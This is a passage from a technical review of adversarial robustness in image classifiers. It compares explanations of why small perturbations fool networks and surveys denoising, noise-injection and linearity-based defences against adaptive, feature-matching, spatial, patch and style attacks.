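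That last condition makes the network fragile. The weights for one class must be at right angles to the points of all d − 1 other classes, which leaves a single direction in d dimensions. The class's own point has a length of about √d, but the network uses only its component along that direction, which is typically about 1. Gao and colleagues isolate this component with a QR decomposition, which rewrites the points in terms of perpendicular directions taken one at a time. They then construct an attack that swaps the outputs of two classes and typically has a length of about 2 for any d. By comparison, the optimal classifier for 150,528 input values tolerates perturbations up to a length of about 274.

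The point is far from every other point but very close to the flat space through the origin and the other points. A nearest-point classifier uses the distances between points, while a linear network that fits every label exactly has to rely on the small distance to the flat space.

A second model has only two classes but 2ᵈ points. Each point is x = Az, where A is a random matrix, z is a list of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the last entry is the label. Points from different classes are again at least a constant times √d apart, yet a perturbation of constant length changes the network's answer. Fragility in this model therefore does not come from having too few examples.

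For non-linear networks the argument is less formal. Suppose a straight line of length L runs from an image to the nearest image of another class. Along this line, the score changes at a rate equal to the length of its gradient times cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient changes the score at a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If that length is similar everywhere, the attacker can produce the same change over a distance of about L × cos θ. When cos θ is 0.1, this distance is about a tenth of L.

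Gao and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with Inception-ResNet-v2. For each of four photographs of English springer spaniels, they found the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The gradient was nearly perpendicular to the line between the two photographs, with cosines mostly below 0.01 in absolute value. The table compares the predicted and measured lengths of the attack, both as fractions of half the distance between the photographs. The measured fractions are recomputed from the lengths in the paper because two of the printed fractions do not match those lengths.

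| Photograph | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

The prediction has the right order of magnitude but does not distinguish between the photographs. The attacks were all nearly the same length (5.80 to 5.87), which may reflect the attack's settings more than the images. Four photographs from one pair of classes are also a small sample for a claim about a "root cause".

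The comparison with an optimal classifier is also hard to apply to photographs. The smallest change that would make a person see an Afghan hound could be much smaller than half the distance to the nearest Afghan hound in a dataset, in which case the network is closer to the ideal than these fractions suggest. In the theory, the data are a known set of points, so the nearest-point rule makes no errors on clean inputs, but comparing pixels with the nearest known image is a poor way to recognise objects in real photographs.

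### How training can create the overlap

Features can become entangled even when there are enough dimensions to keep them all separate. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent. The training images are made from d elements at right angles in d dimensions, so the mutual coherence is zero. Each image contains only a few of the elements, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of their amounts.

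Many of the neurons learned to respond mainly to one element. But every element correlates slightly with the label on average, and each training step adds a little of whatever correlates with it, so the neurons gradually acquired tiny weights on nearly all the other elements. Allen-Zhu and Li call these combinations of tiny weights "dense mixtures".

In an example with made-up numbers, there are 10,000 elements, and an image contains 25 of them in amounts of 0.2 or −0.2, which gives it a length of 1. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on its own element and 0.005 on every other element. Thresholds keep the neurons for absent elements off and have no other effect in this example.

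- On the clean image, the 25 active neurons add up to a score of about 1 in size. The mixture changes each neuron's total by only about 0.005.
- The attacker now shifts all 10,000 amounts by 0.001 in the same direction, a perturbation of length 0.1. The mixture moves each neuron by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.05, and the 25 active neurons together by 1.25. This is enough to reverse the score.
- Without the mixture, the same perturbation would move the score by 0.025, and even the best perturbation of that length would move it by only 0.5.

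The mixtures in the neurons' weights have little effect on clean images because each image contains so few elements. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, the network's error on clean data approaches zero while its error under a small attack approaches 100%, even with unlimited training data. Adversarial training removes the mixtures and makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. They call this "feature purification" because most of each neuron's weight vector stays the same.

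The researchers found a similar pattern in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training raised ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, while most neurons' weights stayed closely aligned with their earlier values. Some of this similarity is expected, because adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained network. The experiments, which date from 2020, show that the weights changed little. Showing that this small change was a dense mixture would be stronger evidence.

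### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions about three things that researchers can measure.

| | Wider hidden layers | Adversarial training | Transfer between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | fewer overlaps, so more robust | stores fewer features or separates them | occurs when features have similar angles |
| Feature compression | no help in the linear model | should make the score use more of the difference between classes | complete in the linear model, because the data determine the outputs |
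| Dense mixtures | no benefit predicted | removes small weights and keeps the main ones | occurs because the data determine the direction of the attack |

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks barely helps distinguish the three explanations, since all of them predict it when networks learn from similar data. Varying the width of a network is a better test. The vision transformers' accuracy under attack stayed flat as width changed, which counts against superposition as the main cause, although those experiments changed only the last hidden layer. Barsbey and colleagues' work on compressible networks suggests that the number of neurons may also be the wrong thing to vary, because a wide layer can still concentrate its weights in a few directions.

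Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples when every class had its own dimension, while Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a network can be fragile when every feature has its own dimension. These results seem to contradict each other, but they involve different tasks and define the correct label differently. Stevinson and colleagues recomputed the label after each attack. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the original label, treating thousands of tiny amounts as noise rather than evidence. In the example above, the attack shifts the sum of all 10,000 amounts by 10, so recomputing the label would change the correct answer too. Whether this counts as an adversarial example depends on whether a sensible observer would ignore such small amounts, as people do with faint patterns in photographs.

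Researchers also disagree about what should happen to non-robust features. Elimadi's networks discarded them. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training mostly keeps existing features and cleans them up. Gao and colleagues go further and suggest that a non-robust feature may be part of a robust one, so removing it from the data would be a mistake. Feature size could explain some of the disagreement, because Elimadi's weak features were smaller than the attack, while the main elements in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem are larger than it. An experiment could track individual features in a single image classifier before and after adversarial training, and compare each feature's strength with the change that the attack causes. This would show which outcome is more common.

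## Does removing or masking the change in the features stop attacks?

Defences test the two accounts of the residual r, provided that the attacker can respond to them. If attacks work by adding noise to a network's features, removing the noise should stop them. If they work by pushing the features along directions that later layers use, an attacker can look for another direction when a defence blocks one.

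### Denoising the image

Liao and colleagues placed a denoiser in front of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They first trained denoisers to make the pixels of attacked images match the originals as closely as possible. One was an autoencoder, which squeezes an image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it. Another was a U-net, an autoencoder with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the narrow layer. The table shows results for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. Pixel error is the average distance from the clean image.

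| Denoiser | Pixel error | Accuracy, attacked images | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% | 76.7% |
| Autoencoder trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% | 58.3% |
| U-net trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% | 75.3% |
| U-net trained on logits | larger than with no denoiser | 69.2% | 76.2% |

The U-net trained on pixels removed 62% of the error without improving accuracy. The autoencoder left more than twice as much error but gave much better accuracy on attacked images. Yoon and colleagues' denoisers later showed a similar mismatch between pixel error and accuracy.

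To find the cause, Liao and colleagues measured the residual at each layer, relative to the clean features, for 30 attacked images. After denoising, the residual started small but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was nearly as large as without the denoiser, and much larger than the residual from Gaussian noise. The denoiser had removed most of the perturbation but left enough of the part that the network amplifies to cause this growth.

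They therefore trained the U-net to match the network's logits for the clean image instead of its pixels. This raised accuracy to 69.2%, although the output was further from the clean image than the attacked image was. The denoiser overcorrected for the perturbation and also added changes of its own that favoured the correct class. Denoisers also worked on a network and classes they had not been trained on. One trained with Inception v3 raised a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, and one trained on 750 classes raised accuracy on the other 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%. The effect of these attacks was regular enough for a second network to learn to counteract it.

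But all of these attacks were designed without taking the denoiser into account. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) tested it against an attacker who knew about it. Accuracy fell to 0% when each pixel value could change by at most 4 out of 255, and the attacker could always make the network output a label of their choice. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a second defence, which randomly replaced pixels with their neighbours and then denoised the image.

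A made-up example shows why a defence fitted to fixed noise can fail like this. Suppose a classifier's score is a + 0.1b, where a and b are two pixels and b is zero in every clean image. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the best attack lowers both pixels by ε, which lowers the score by 1.1ε. Since b now equals the change in a, a denoiser trained on such attacks can undo them exactly by replacing a with a − b and setting b to zero.

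The denoiser and classifier together compute the score a − b. An attacker who knows this lowers a by ε and raises b by ε, so the score falls by 2ε. The defended classifier is easier to attack than the original, even though the denoiser is perfect on the attacks it was trained on. In general, adding a denoiser creates a new network with its own Jacobian, and training on old attacks does little to limit how strongly that network responds to perturbations in other directions.

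Liao and colleagues acknowledged that their "white-box" attacks were of the kind Carlini and David Wagner had called oblivious, made by someone unaware of the defence. Athalye and Carlini replied that this category was meant only to expose defences that fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even a black-box attacker may know which defence a system uses, without knowing its parameters.

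The denoiser was also vulnerable to attackers with no access to it. An entry based on it won a 2017 competition with 107 teams. Xie and colleagues later tested the winner against the competition's five best attacks, with a limit of 32, and it classified 0.04% of images correctly under all five.

The early success shows that the residual from a known set of attacks is predictable, but attackers can still produce other damaging residuals when that one is cancelled, as the later failure shows. Yun and colleagues' detector, which looks for unusual shifts between layers, had the same weakness against adaptive attacks.

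### Denoising the features

Xie and colleagues put denoising steps inside the network, where they had seen activations spread over irrelevant parts of the image. They also trained the whole network on attacks computed through those steps, so that the attacks could be adapted to the defence.

Their best denoising step was non-local means, which replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

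yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ

xⱼ holds the features at position j, f is larger for positions with similar features, and C usually makes the weights add up to 1. With softmax weights, this is the same calculation as attention in a transformer. A small convolution then processes the result, and a shortcut adds the output to the original features to keep useful detail.

Averaging features across positions removes independent noise better than a shift common to all of them. Suppose nine positions have the same clean features and get equal weights. If an attack adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.9 at each position, averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.3. If the attack instead shifts all nine by 0.9 in the same direction, averaging leaves the shift unchanged. Averaging therefore suits the view that attacks add noise to the features, and an attacker can get around it by making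 the change consistent across similar positions.

The researchers added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152 and tested it on ImageNet against PGD attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 16 on a 256-level scale and aimed for randomly chosen classes.

| Network | Clean images | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial training and denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

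Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, and the denoising blocks added about three percentage points. The extra parameters do not explain this gain, because blocks with the same number of parameters but no denoising did worse. Even a simple average over neighbouring positions helped, but the convolution in the block mattered as much as the averaging. Without the convolution, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 52.1%, slightly below that of the network without blocks.

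The blocks improved accuracy on clean images by nearly as much as on attacked ones. They may therefore have made the adversarially trained network better at recognising images in general, rather than removing noise caused by attacks. Measuring the residual with and without the blocks would help settle this, but Xie and colleagues found such comparisons difficult because adding a block changes the size and distribution of all the features. Their evidence that the blocks removed feature noise is a set of feature maps that look cleaner after the denoising step.

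The gain was also smaller in a stricter test. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) let the attacker aim for any wrong class. The attacker could then choose a class similar to the image, such as another breed of dog, whereas a random target class may look nothing like it. On 1,000 images, the published networks had 7.5% accuracy with the blocks and 6.3% without them. Qin and colleagues also trained their own versions for a limit of 4, which had 38.9% accuracy with the blocks and 39.7% without. With 1,000 images, differences of about one point could be due to chance.

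Unlike the image denoiser, feature denoising still worked against attacks designed with knowledge of it, but probably because of the adversarial training. If independent noise in the features were the main cause of errors, averaging it out should have helped more.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks listed there. The best on CIFAR-10 had 75.28% accuracy with pixel changes limited to 8 on the 255 scale, compared with 46% under PGD for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. The best on ImageNet had 62.12% with a limit of 4. Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. The CIFAR-10 leader had 93.6% accuracy on these, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary network.

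These figures depend on the attack used. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven ImageNet classifiers were 2.3 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD.

The CIFAR-10 leader also masks small changes in its features. It uses the method of *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds a step before every activation function of an adversarially trained network. If a value is close to its channel's average over the training images, the step replaces it with that average. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the step replaces values from 0.1 to 0.3, a change from 0.15 to 0.25 disappears, but a larger change can get through.

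A network of the same architecture without masking had 73.71% accuracy, so masking adds only about 1.6 points. Even that gain needs careful testing, because gradients are zero throughout the flat masked range. An attack that relies on gradients could therefore miss a perturbation large enough to leave the range.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a larger gain from a related method that strengthens some activations and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, the method raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy over several attacks by 4.99 points. Both methods add to adversarial training instead of replacing it.

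### Adding noise to hidden layers

Some researchers add noise to the features during training, so that the later layers learn to tolerate it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, used noise that follows the gradient. Let nₘ be the noise in layer m and gₘ the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's activations. Each of k steps updates the noise by

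nₘ ← (1 − η)nₘ + (ε/k) × gₘ/‖gₘ‖

where η controls how fast old noise fades and ε controls the size of the new noise. Ordinary training already computes gₘ, so each step costs little extra. The network trains only on clean images, and the noise is switched off afterwards.

For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the results depended on the attack:

| Training | Clean images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
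| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.1% | 41.4% | 42.4% |
| Noise in hidden layers | 91.7% | 28.9% | 48.1% |

Adversarial training had the better lowest accuracy, which matters most because an attacker can choose the attack. But hidden noise kept nearly all of the clean accuracy. It also cut errors under common corruptions such as blur and snow to 76% of the ordinary network's on a standard index, whereas adding Gaussian noise to the input raised them to 117%.

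The network was most robust when noise was added to only the first four layers, and noise in a single layer helped less the deeper that layer was. Liu and colleagues explain that noise added early passes through more weight matrices, so it can change the output more. They tested the layers with single-step attacks, so the pattern might differ under PGD. Because this noise follows the gradient, its success is evidence that networks can learn to resist directed changes in their features, not that the residual behaves like random noise.

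### Matching the noise to the residual

Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, used random noise with the same covariance as the residuals that attacks cause. They attacked a small network trained on Fashion MNIST clothing images, recorded r at one layer for the training images, and computed its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each neuron's residual and the covariance between every pair of neurons. They then added Gaussian noise with this covariance at the same layer, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later ones on clean images.

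They compared three kinds of noise with the same average variance. Full noise used the whole covariance matrix, diagonal noise kept each neuron's variance but dropped the correlations, and identity noise gave every neuron the same variance. The table shows accuracy with noise at the second layer and a limit of 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and Square is a black-box attack.

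| Attack | Full | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Single gradient step | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The correlations between neurons helped most against the strongest white-box attacks, but the advantage depended on the layer and the size of the attack. At the first layer, with a limit of 0.10, accuracy under AutoPGD was 56% with diagonal noise and 49% with full noise. Diagonal noise was also generally better against weak attacks, possibly because the full matrix has many more numbers to estimate.

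The noise also worked against attacks other than the one used to shape it. Covariances from AutoPGD, PGD and the single-step attack gave nearly the same robustness. A covariance from Square was less effective against strong white-box attacks.

More surprisingly, the defense also worked when the researchers computed the covariance from images with Gaussian noise instead of attacked images. Under AutoPGD with a limit of 0.04, accuracy was 69% with this covariance and 72% with the one from AutoPGD. With a limit of 0.18, the Gaussian version was better, at 33% compared with 25%. Covariances from most other image changes, such as rotation and motion blur, gave little or no protection.

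The Jacobian J of the early layers may explain this. If a pixel change δ produces a feature residual r ≈ Jδ, and the pixel changes have covariance Σ, the residual has covariance JΣJᵀ. For independent pixel noise with variance σ², this is σ²JJᵀ, which is largest along the directions that the early layers stretch most. Attacks tend to change the features along the same directions, so training with noise of this covariance makes the later layers rely less on them.

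For example, suppose the early layers double changes in one feature and leave changes in another as they are. Typical images of two classes have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With equal noise on both features, the best linear readout direction is (1, 1), and the shortest perturbation that flips the classification of a typical image has length 0.89. If the noise variances are instead 4 and 1, to match the stretching, the best readout direction is (0.25, 1), and the shortest such perturbation has length 1.12.

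This supports an intermediate account, in which the residual has preferred directions but doesn't depend on the particular image. Matching the covariance retains only part of the residual's structure. Covariance doesn't distinguish r from −r. It also subtracts the average residual, so a universal perturbation that moved every image's features by the same amount would contribute nothing to it.

With a limit of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 57% with full noise and 74% with adversarial training. What the noise model leaves out may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because adversarial training can also change the early layers, which Preble and colleagues froze. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. They suggest that the ideal noise would vary less in the direction that separates the classes, which is the direction in which a successful attack moves the features.

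### Attacks that average over the noise

If a defence draws new noise every time the network runs, an attacker has to choose δ before knowing the draw. The gradient for one draw partly reflects noise that won't occur again, so an attack that follows it may fail even if an effective perturbation exists. An attacker who knows how the noise is generated can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

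If V is the mean squared distance between the gradient for a single draw and the true average gradient, averaging K draws reduces the mean squared error to V/K. Noisier gradients therefore require more draws. A test that uses too few draws can make a defence look secure when more draws would have let the attack succeed.

*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much averaging over the noise can strengthen an attack. In a small CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise added to the input, accuracy was 25.5% under an ordinary attack and 12.0% under one that averaged over the noise. Combining noise with bilateral filtering, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy was only 62.4%, so more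 than half of the gain disappeared. Averaging reduced the largest network's accuracy much less, from 74.3% to 73.0%.

Preble and colleagues' defence needs the same kind of test because its noise also changes from run to run. If an attack does not average over the noise, the measured accuracy is only an upper limit.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, make the averaging difficult. They freeze an adversarially trained network and insert small trainable functions, called adapters, before its ReLUs. They train the adapters with Gaussian noise on the input, using attacks that average over four draws, and then add 50 passes of bilateral filtering. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two attacks from AutoAttack, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

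| Version | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Noise and adapters | 83.0% | 70.0% |
| Same, with the noise switched off at test time | 81.9% | 37.4% |
| Noise, adapters and filter | 82.3% | 76.1% |

Noise without adapters gave only 39.0%, so the adapters are essential. But with the noise switched off, the adapted network was less robust than the original. The adapters had made the network sensitive to different perturbations in different runs, without making it less sensitive in any single run.

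For the same image under two draws of noise, the average cosine between gradients was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.001 with the adapters. A perturbation that causes a damaging residual under one draw may therefore do little under the next. This could be real protection, because the attacker has to use the same δ for every draw. The variation between draws also makes μ very hard to estimate.

If the gradients are all about equally long, a cosine of 0.001 means that the average of 30 draws has a cosine of only about 0.17 with μ. Reaching 0.7 would take about 1,000 draws. PGD partly makes up for this by using new draws at every step. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 74.9% with 5 draws per step to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, so the attack was still getting stronger at the largest number of draws tested.

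With the filter, accuracy fell only from 80.5% with 5 draws to 79.7% with 30. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering makes the defence more stable. But Stalder and colleagues suspect that bilateral filtering partly masks gradients, which would also make extra draws less useful. Two other tests support DIGN. Accuracy was 75.8% under an attack designed for noise and filtering, and 75.7% under Square, a gradient-free attack allowed up to 5,000 queries per image.

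DIGN's 76.1% is slightly above the best result on RobustBench, with a much smaller network. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ye and colleagues used a reduced version of AutoAttack for their main test. Attacks with many more draws would show how much of the gain remains. If it does remain, that will show that a network can resist attacks without making the residual small, as long as no single perturbation works across most draws.

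### Making the network respond less

A network can also learn to mask its own gradients. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD attacks with different numbers of steps, then tested them with a much stronger attack. Training with one or two steps gave 0.0% accuracy, while training with four gave 45.9%. The networks trained on weak attacks had become so non-linear around each image that a few gradient steps no longer found the perturbations that caused errors, though the stronger attack still did.

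To prevent this, Qin and colleagues measure how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line within the permitted distance:

γ = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

The change in loss under any permitted attack is then at most |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ. The training method penalises both terms, which makes the loss flatter and closer to linear. On ImageNet with a limit of 4, it gave 47.0% accuracy, about seven points more than standard adversarial training and eight more than adversarial training with denoising blocks.

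The method limits how much a perturbation can change the loss, rather than trying to recover the clean features. That change depends on the residual's component along the directions that the later layers use. Adversarial training has a similar effect, which fits the smaller singular values that Roth and colleagues measured and the reduced superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks. These defences have held up better than the image denoiser because they reduce the network's response to many possible perturbations, while the denoiser cancels the residual from a few known ones.

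Even so, with a perturbation limit of 16, every ImageNet network that Qin and colleagues tested had less than 8% accuracy when the attacker could aim for any wrong class. At that size, the perturbations are visible, and the attacked images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes over the original picture. The residual they leave probably reflects real evidence for another class, which a denoiser could not remove without also removing features that the classifier needs.

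## Which attacks fall outside these models?

Models of the residual r usually rest on four assumptions: the attack adds a small change δ to the pixels, a clean version of the input exists to subtract, the network responds almost linearly to δ, and the attacker wants a different label. Some attacks break at least one. Researchers can usually still compute r for these attacks, but r may not measure damage to the features, and a limit on the size of δ may be little help in estimating r.

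### Copying another image's features

An attacker can target the features and ignore the label. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this with pairs of photographs, a source x and a guide g. They searched for the perturbation of the source that best copies the guide's features at a chosen layer:

minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

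They measured the match by dividing the remaining distance to the guide's features by the original distance, so 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect copy. The table shows average results for Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, with ε on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Layer | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

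At ε = 10, the distortion was negligible to the eye, and no trace of the guide was visible. Yet when the attack targeted the last hidden layer, the network gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95 of 100 pairs and never the source's. In a similar test, the attacked image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71 of 100 pairs.

A ratio of 0.12 almost completely determines the residual:

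r = (h(g) − h(x)) + e

where e is 12% as long as the difference in brackets. Whatever direction e has, the cosine between r and that difference is at least 0.99. The residual is therefore nearly the same as the difference between two ordinary photographs, and about as long. Independent noise would instead leave the source's features in place and add a pattern that matches no particular photograph.

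Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the attacked features looked natural. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of the guide's neighbours, and the attacked features fitted it about as well as the features of nearby natural images did. Features from an attack on the label fitted their own neighbourhood much less well. A detector that looks for unnatural features at one layer could therefore miss a feature-matching attack.

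Because r is calculated by subtracting h(x), the two have a correlation of −0.71 when the source's and guide's features are unrelated and equally spread. A strongly negative correlation therefore would not show that the attack specifically opposed the clean features.

The attack also violates the assumption that features respond almost linearly to the perturbation. When Sabour and colleagues computed δ from the first-order approximation h(x) + Jδ, the attacked features were still at least 80% as far from the guide's features as the original ones were. As with some attacks on the label, the Jacobian at the clean image isn't enough to compute the attack, though the response could still be nearly linear over short steps.

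Networks with random weights were vulnerable too. At ε = 10, the ratio at the last hidden layer was 0.26 with ordinary random weights and 0.12 with random orthogonal ones, the same as after training. Feature matching therefore doesn't require features learned from data. The match was also largely specific to one network, as with adversarial "bugs". Other networks misclassified 54% of the attacked images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

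Similar attacks work on systems that have no classes. *Anti-I2V* (2026) protects photographs from misuse in video generators by moving the photographs' features towards those of an unrelated image at many layers. *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (2026) perturbs photographs to mislead systems that work out where a picture was taken by retrieving similar ones. Even when changes were limited to 2 out of 255, the retrieved pictures differed sharply from the original location. Because these systems have no readout direction between two classes, researchers would have to measure r against the direction that matters for the task.

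### Erasing the image's own features

Attacks on the label can leave much of the original image's information in the features. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, tested this with an image-captioning network fine-tuned from the image classifier Inception-V3. They computed attacks on the original classifier, with a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255, and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The table also shows the cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the classifier's logits.

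| Input | Cosine distance | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 103.2 |
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 0.51 | 48.0 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 0.49 | 47.1 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| White noise instead of an image | – | 2.8 |

PGD cut the caption score to just under half its original value. The researchers' own Feature Disruptive Attack reduced it nearly to the level of white noise, even though its cosine distance was only slightly larger. The overall change in the features was a poor guide to how much usable information remained. The gap persisted when the researchers attacked the captioning network directly, with scores of 31.7 under PGD and 4.1 under the new attack, so better transfer to that network can't alone explain it.

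The attack uses no label. At each position in a layer, it averages the clean activations over all channels, then tries to lower the activations that were above this average and raise those that were below it. It does this at every layer by increasing

log(length of the low activations) − log(length of the high activations)

Suppose an attack changes four activations from (5, 3, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 3, 4). The residual is (−3, −2, 2, 3), and its correlation with the clean activations is −0.95. Independent noise would not produce such a reversal, so the residual-correlation account describes this attack well even though the attacker ignores the readout direction.

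Ordinary attacks often only reorder classes the network already ranked highly. On ResNet-152, with a perturbation limit of 4, a version of PGD that targets the gap between logits changed 99.6% of predicted labels. On average, the new label had ranked fifth before the attack, and the old one fell only to 22nd out of 1,000. With the Feature Disruptive Attack, the new label had ranked about 413th, and the old one fell to about 380th.

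Other attacks on features depend less on the image. *NAT* (2025) examined attacks that train a network to generate perturbations. These attacks produced nearly the same pattern for every image and mainly disturbed a few neurons linked to one concept, so their residuals may resemble those of universal perturbations.

### Rotations, shifts and patches

A small rotation or shift hardly changes how a picture looks, but can change its pixels a great deal. Suppose a 32-by-32 colour image has vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount, so δ has a length of about 55. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the length of δ is at most about 1.7.

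Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. They tried a grid of combinations on each image and kept the worst. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

Gradient methods were much weaker than this grid search. The loss rose and fell many times as the angle and shift changed, so a gradient search could stop at a poor local peak. A model based on a smooth, nearly linear response to the attacker's choices would therefore underestimate the danger. Networks that resisted changes to individual pixels did not necessarily resist rotations and shifts.

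Subtracting the clean features can also mislead. Suppose a feature map is active at one position, and a shift moves the activation from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). The residual is (0, −1, 1, 0), which is 1.41 times as long as the clean features. But if the next layer averages over positions, it outputs 0.25 both times. Researchers can avoid this by lining up the two maps first, or by measuring r after the network has combined the positions.

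Shifting an image by one pixel can change its final features too. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop of a larger photograph by one pixel and used the features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. The worst one-pixel shift changed the retrieved picture for 43% of images with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and for 38% with DINOv2, another large image model. It changed the predicted label for only 15% and 7%, respectively. A different match doesn't necessarily mean a large residual, since two pictures may have been almost equally similar to the original.

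Turning the object itself goes further. It brings new surfaces into view, so the pixels in the images before and after the turn don't correspond exactly. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) found that rotating a 3D model of an object by as little as 8 degrees could make Inception-v3 misclassify it.

An adversarial patch is a visible square or sticker that covers part of the image. If p is the patch, then δ = p − x inside the covered area and zero elsewhere. The same patch gives a different δ on each image because it replaces different pixels. A 32-by-32 patch covers only 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but if it changes each value it covers by 0.5, δ has a length of about 28, which is longer than the δ of an attack that changes every value in the image by 16 out of 255.

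*STRAP-ViT* (2026) explains that patches affect vision transformers partly by drawing attention away from the object. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches made with a method designed for convolutional networks cut one transformer's accuracy from 99.4% to 33.4%. Attack success rates across the transformers ranged from 40% to over 99%. Comparing the patch with a plain square of the same size and position would show how much of the residual comes from covering part of the image.

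### Changes of style

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that alters an image's colours, textures and outlines. This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who removed squares from perturbations. The attack takes the features from an early part of VGG-19 and rescales each channel's mean and standard deviation by separate factors, usually of up to 1.5, while keeping the pattern of activations. A decoder network then turns the new features back into an image. When people had to pick the more realistic of an original and an attacked image, they chose the attacked one 41.9% of the time.

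The table shows results for an ImageNet network with Xie and colleagues' adversarial training and denoising blocks. Distances are ℓ2 norms. "Decoder only" means the image passed through the decoder without a change of style.

| Change | Pixel distance | Feature distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.3% |
| PGD | 9.2 | 227 | 12.5% |
| Decoder only | 44.7 | 214 | 64.0% |
| Style attack | 54.9 | 236 | 1.3% |

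The harmless decoder moved the pixels almost five times as far as PGD did. A bound that multiplies the length of δ by the network's greatest possible amplification would therefore rank the harmless change as more dangerous. Feature distance is no better at predicting harm, because the decoder and the style attack moved the features by similar distances but had opposite effects on accuracy.

Xu and colleagues report that their attack and PGD move the features by similar amounts. But before measuring, they gave every channel the same mean and standard deviation, which removes the changes their attack makes at that layer. They also measured features in VGG-19 rather than in the attacked network, so their table does not show the residual that changed the label.

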